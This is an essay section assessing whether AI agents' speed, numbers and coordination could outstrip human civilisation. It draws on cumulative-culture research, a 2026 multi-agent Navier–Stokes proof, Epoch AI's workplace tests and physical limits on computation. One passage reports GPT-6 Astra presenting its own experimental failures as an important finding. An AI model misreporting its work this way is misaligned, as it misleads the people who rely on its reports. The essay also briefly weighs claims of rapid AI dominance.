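AI would have an advantage over people if it used tools that no person could use equally well. Coding agents already write small programs for a single task and then discard them. The agents' owners can easily keep copies, but with millions of programs, someone would have to work out which ones are worth reusing. People would probably give that job to an AI too.

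## Advantages of speed, copying and coordination over human civilisation

Even if solvers, simulators and chess engines never improved again and everyone had the same ones, a general AI could do the rest of the work faster than people, run thousands of copies of itself and organise them better than a company organises its staff. Premise 5 of the bottleneck argument is that these abilities add only a bounded advantage. How far they could take an AI past civilisation depends partly on what makes civilisation so capable.

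### Where civilisation's ability comes from

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that individual intelligence explains little of humanity's success. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior and lived partly on nardoo, a fern that local people made into flour. The local people prepared it in a way that removed most of a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills did not follow this method, which probably contributed to their deaths. The people who used it didn't need to know why it worked, because they had learned it from earlier generations. Anthropologists call this build-up of inherited knowledge cumulative culture.

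Henrich describes a population that shares what it learns as a "collective brain", and illustrates the idea with two imaginary groups. Each "Genius" has a 10% chance of coming up with a certain invention and has one friend to learn from. Each "Butterfly" has a 0.1% chance and ten friends. Learning from a friend who has the invention works half the time. If *p* is the chance of inventing it alone and *k* the number of friends, the share of the group that ends up with the invention, *q*, satisfies

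*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − (1 − *q*/2)ᵏ).

The solution is about 18% for the Geniuses and 99.9% for the Butterflies, although the Geniuses are a hundred times as inventive.

AI agents can send each other exact copies of a file, which gives them a large advantage in sharing inventions. If learning from a friend always worked, an invention would eventually reach every Genius too, even if each had only one friend.

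Human collective ability also takes a lot of time and effort to maintain. A scientist trains for over twenty years, and the next generation has to start from the beginning. Communication becomes harder as groups grow, because *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 10,000 people form about 50 million. Large organisations therefore restrict who talks to whom, which loses information. Researchers who keep their work private until it is finished often repeat what others have already done.

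Copying a trained model avoids most of the training cost, but 10,000 agents still form the same 50 million pairs.

### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines so many smaller minds that together they far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom argues that any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

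In Bostrom's example of a **speed** advantage, a mind that ran a million times as fast as a human one could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Amdahl's law limits the overall gain, because the extra speed shortens only the part of a job that consists of thinking.

**Numbers** help when people can divide a job into parts. They help less when every worker has the same blind spots, which is a serious problem for copies of one model. If *n* copies estimate the same quantity and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging

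*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 copies are worth about ten independent estimators. Human experts also share textbooks and fashions, but they differ more in training and experience than copies of a single model do.

**Quality** is the hardest to measure, and neither of the other two can always replace it. A thousand chimpanzees could not do a mathematician's work, however long they had. Whether an AI could surpass human experts to the same degree depends on how close those experts already are to the best possible performance.

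### Room above the best experts

Kaj Sotala uses research on human expertise to address this question in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). Beginners typically compare all the options carefully, while experts recognise a situation and know which few details matter. A firefighter at an ordinary garage fire knows at once what to do, and mentally works through the possibilities only when something looks unfamiliar. Sotala expects AI to need similar "mental representations", because no system can consider every possibility.

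People develop these representations through practice with feedback, which some professions hardly provide. The psychologist James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the experts who perform well, and parole officers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. Unlike weather forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right, intelligence analysts may never find out.

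Experts can therefore perform badly either because the outcome is unpredictable or because they have never had a good chance to learn. Only the first reason would hold back an AI with better feedback. It isn't easy to tell which reason applies. For example, Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task was impossible.

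In Tetlock's later tournaments, where most questions were about the following months, the superforecasters beat professional analysts who had access to classified information, even though most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects. In the first year they scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5. Their forecasts for events 300 days away were also more accurate than other participants' forecasts for events 100 days away. Forecasts could clearly be more accurate than the professionals' over these periods, but this doesn't refute Kahneman and Klein, who were writing about much longer ones.

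The opposing view is that returns to intelligence fall off quickly. Sotala quotes the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty accumulates the further ahead one predicts, until extra computing power no longer helps. Since good decisions depend on predictions, this would limit how much intelligence is useful.

Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think that humans are near them. That is a good reply to Lawrence. Sotala's further conclusion, that an AI might become a dominant power within days or weeks, has much less support because it rests on the lack of any known minimum time for such a rise rather than on evidence that one could happen so fast.

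### The Navier–Stokes proof

The strongest recent evidence for what speed and numbers can do is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∆**u** + **f**.

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and **f** any outside force. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, in a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth outside force.

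For any chosen flow, the equation gives the outside force needed to produce it. The difficulty is finding a flow that blows up while that force stays smooth. In the much simpler equation d*u*/d*t* = *u*² + *f*, the solution *u* = 2/(1 − *t*) becomes infinite at *t* = 1, but so does the force it needs, −2/(1 − *t*)². The solution *u* = 1/(1 − *t*) also becomes infinite at *t* = 1, but d*u*/d*t* and *u*² are equal at every moment before then, so the force is zero. The agents' flow is a vortex that narrows and stretches as it speeds up. The terms in its equation also grow enormous but almost cancel, leaving a smooth force.

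According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard a rumour on September 1 that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They set an unreleased model to work on all the open problems and some easier questions. The agents worked in groups and could run code, search a stored copy of the internet, and send messages within their own group. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that smooth flows never break down, and others that they can.

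One of the easier questions concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a flow that blows up with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched to a newer version of the model during the effort, and used the coding tool Codex to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents, had a proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

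The table puts the scale in human terms, assuming that all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours and that a person works 2,000 hours a year. The price, reported in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, is the company's estimate of what a customer would have paid.

| | Amount | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 880,000 agent-hours | 440 years for one person |
| Text written | 130 billion tokens | About 3,400 years for one person to read |
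| Messages sent | 2.7 million | One for every 48,000 tokens written |
| Price to a customer | $15 million | About $34,000 per working year |

Many agents joined partway through, so the true working time was less than 440 years and the price per working year was higher. Human civilisation could still supply 440 years of work, since 440 mathematicians could do it in a year. But nobody could have recruited them, taught them the same background and moved them from one problem to another within a week. The agents also seem to have avoided the burden of communicating across 50 million pairs by sending few messages. On average, an agent wrote about a short book's worth of text for every message it sent.

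GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours checking the result by translating the proof into Lean. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, people still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked means the same as the original problem, which is much less work than checking the proof.

### Whether the agents outdid mathematicians or drew on them

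The agents' strategy closely follows one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, according to the European Mathematical Society (2026). Scientific American reports that most experts had omitted the outside force from the equations because they assumed it did not affect whether a flow could blow up. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that it might offer a way to tackle the problem.

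Their method adds together an infinite series of flows, each of which is harmless and needs only a smooth force. By 2023 they had used it to make a version of the Euler equations blow up, but they still had to find a way to keep the combined force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

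The dispute concerns two other people, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. In a private collaboration, they had spent about a year developing the same approach with help from several language models, including OpenAI's. By August 22, they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They announced it on September 7, earlier than planned, because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. OpenAI made its own announcement hours later.

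Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had then adopted their method. He also raised the possibility that its models had benefited from the pair's sessions with Codex, which is the main question in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

OpenAI denies this. Sébastien Bubeck, one of its mathematicians, said that its model solved the Euler problem by entirely different means, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The Navier–Stokes proof did use a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company thought it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out. It also says that Buckmaster's prompts from the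 preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

Lean can't settle the dispute, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not where the ideas came from. But even if OpenAI is right on every point, the rumour was valuable, because the company learned from it that these problems might be within reach and therefore worth millions of dollars of computing.

Every mathematician draws on earlier work, so the agents' use of human work also doesn't show that they failed to go beyond it. The bottleneck argument depends on how long people with ordinary software would have needed to supply the missing step, which nobody knows. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not found it in about three years, and Buckmaster and Alpöge made slow progress for most of a year even with language models.

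On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, according to the mathematician Terence Tao. This is a stronger result than blow-up with a smooth force, because a force of zero is also smooth. People who direct AI can evidently still compete with a company's fleet of agents, but they rely on general AI as well as specialised algorithms.

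The dispute could also weaken the human collective brain. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. If they decide they can't, they will have to give up either the tools or some control over their ideas.

### The same kind of model in an office

Two months later, Epoch AI published much less impressive results for tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six models by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their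 own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in October, in which each model attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

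GPT-6 Astra made the most telling mistake in that round. It was running a small experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). This would have misled a reader who trusted the report, so somebody has to find such mistakes before anyone can use the rest of the output. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that the model saves 65% of the work.

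No model passed any task, partly because of how the tasks were selected. Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and the group now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, only tasks that AI fails will remain.

### Does automatic checking explain the difference?

The benefit of making many attempts at a problem depends heavily on how well the answers can be checked. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer, which a perfect checker will find. But if the checker also accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 100 of them will pass too, and a random choice among the accepted answers will be correct only about 1% of the time. Large numbers of agents are therefore far more useful in mathematics than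 in a field where nobody can reliably recognise a good answer.

Feedback also affects what a system can learn, as Sotala's account of human expertise would predict. Epoch AI's staff can grade far fewer research plans than Lean can grade proofs, and they may disagree about which plans are good. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement.

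But automatic checking can't be the whole explanation. According to OpenAI, the proof was translated into Lean after the agents had found it. During the search, the agents and OpenAI's staff had to decide which unfinished ideas looked promising, which no program could do for them. The two tests also differed in much more than checking. One used a stronger, unreleased model, with thousands of agents working for several days while people redirected the work, whereas the other gave public models one attempt each. OpenAI also chose which of its attempts to pursue, and reported the ones that worked.

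A fairer comparison would give Epoch AI's tasks to a large group of agents that could criticise and revise each other's drafts. If their work still fell short, that would be good evidence that they lack judgement. The models' preference for their own output suggests that mutual criticism might not help much, at least among copies of the same model.

### How many agents there could be

The number of AI agents the world can run is growing quickly. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Raw computing power understates the gain because running a language model also depends on other features of a chip, such as how fast it can read from memory. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the new computing capacity added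 each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses these trends to estimate how many human workers AI agents could equal. Because the supply of fast memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, the paper estimates the number of chips from projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027, then multiplies it by the number of agents each chip could run. Running day and night, agents based on the most capable public models could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure would be about 8 billion.

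The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers, fewer than even the lowest figure. But the world has roughly 3.7 billion workers of all kinds, and 700 million would be less than a fifth of them. Hours are also a poor measure of output. In the Navier–Stokes effort, each agent wrote about 1,850 words a minute on average, nearly eight times as fast as an adult reads, but much of the text may have been of no use.

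These are upper limits on what the hardware could do. If data centres were finished late, the agents would be delayed too, and companies also need chips for training and experiments. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so agents will probably not be cheap enough to use without limit. A company can put 10,000 agents on a famous problem more easily than on each customer's delivery routes.

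### What speed and numbers cannot remove

**Slow experiments** still take just as long, but good planning can reduce how many have to run one after another. Suppose that one of 1,000 batches of seed carries a disease that takes a month to show. A grower who tests half the batches together, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, needs ten months. The grower could instead number the batches in binary, with ten digits each, and prepare ten mixed samples at once. The first sample contains seed from every batch whose first digit is 1, the second from every batch whose second digit is 1, and so on. After one month, reading each diseased sample as a 1 and each healthy sample as a 0 gives the number of the infected batch.

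No amount of intelligence can shorten that last month without a faster test for the disease. The method also works only when the grower can choose all the tests in advance, which isn't possible for clinical trials that build on one another's results.

**Chaotic systems** limit prediction in the way that Lawrence describes. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size δ, doubles every *d* days and makes a forecast useless once it reaches size Δ, the forecast stays useful for

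*d* × log₂(Δ/δ)

days. With a doubling time of two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and measurements a million times as accurate by about 40. In real weather, the smallest errors grow faster than this, so the gain would be smaller still. Faster thinking doesn't improve the measurements, and neither do more copies of the same forecaster.

An AI that reacts quickly may not always need to predict far ahead, because it can sometimes avoid the consequences of an event it could not have predicted. Nobody can forecast which roads will be blocked on a particular morning three months from now, but a delivery company that can replan all its routes within seconds hardly needs to know. Reacting quickly doesn't work for decisions that take years to carry out, such as where to build a port.

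**Physical limits on computation** are much further away. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information uses at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, far less than today's chips use. The limit still rules out solving hard problems by brute force. A computer that erased just one bit for each of 2²⁰⁰ possible answers would need the Sun's entire output for about 380,000 years. Computers that never erase information could in principle avoid this limit, but they would still need time for every step.

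The speed of light limits coordination. A signal takes at least 0.067 seconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, halfway around the world. To a mind running a million times as fast as a human one, that would feel like more than 18 hours. Such minds would have to work close together or accept long waits for each other's replies.
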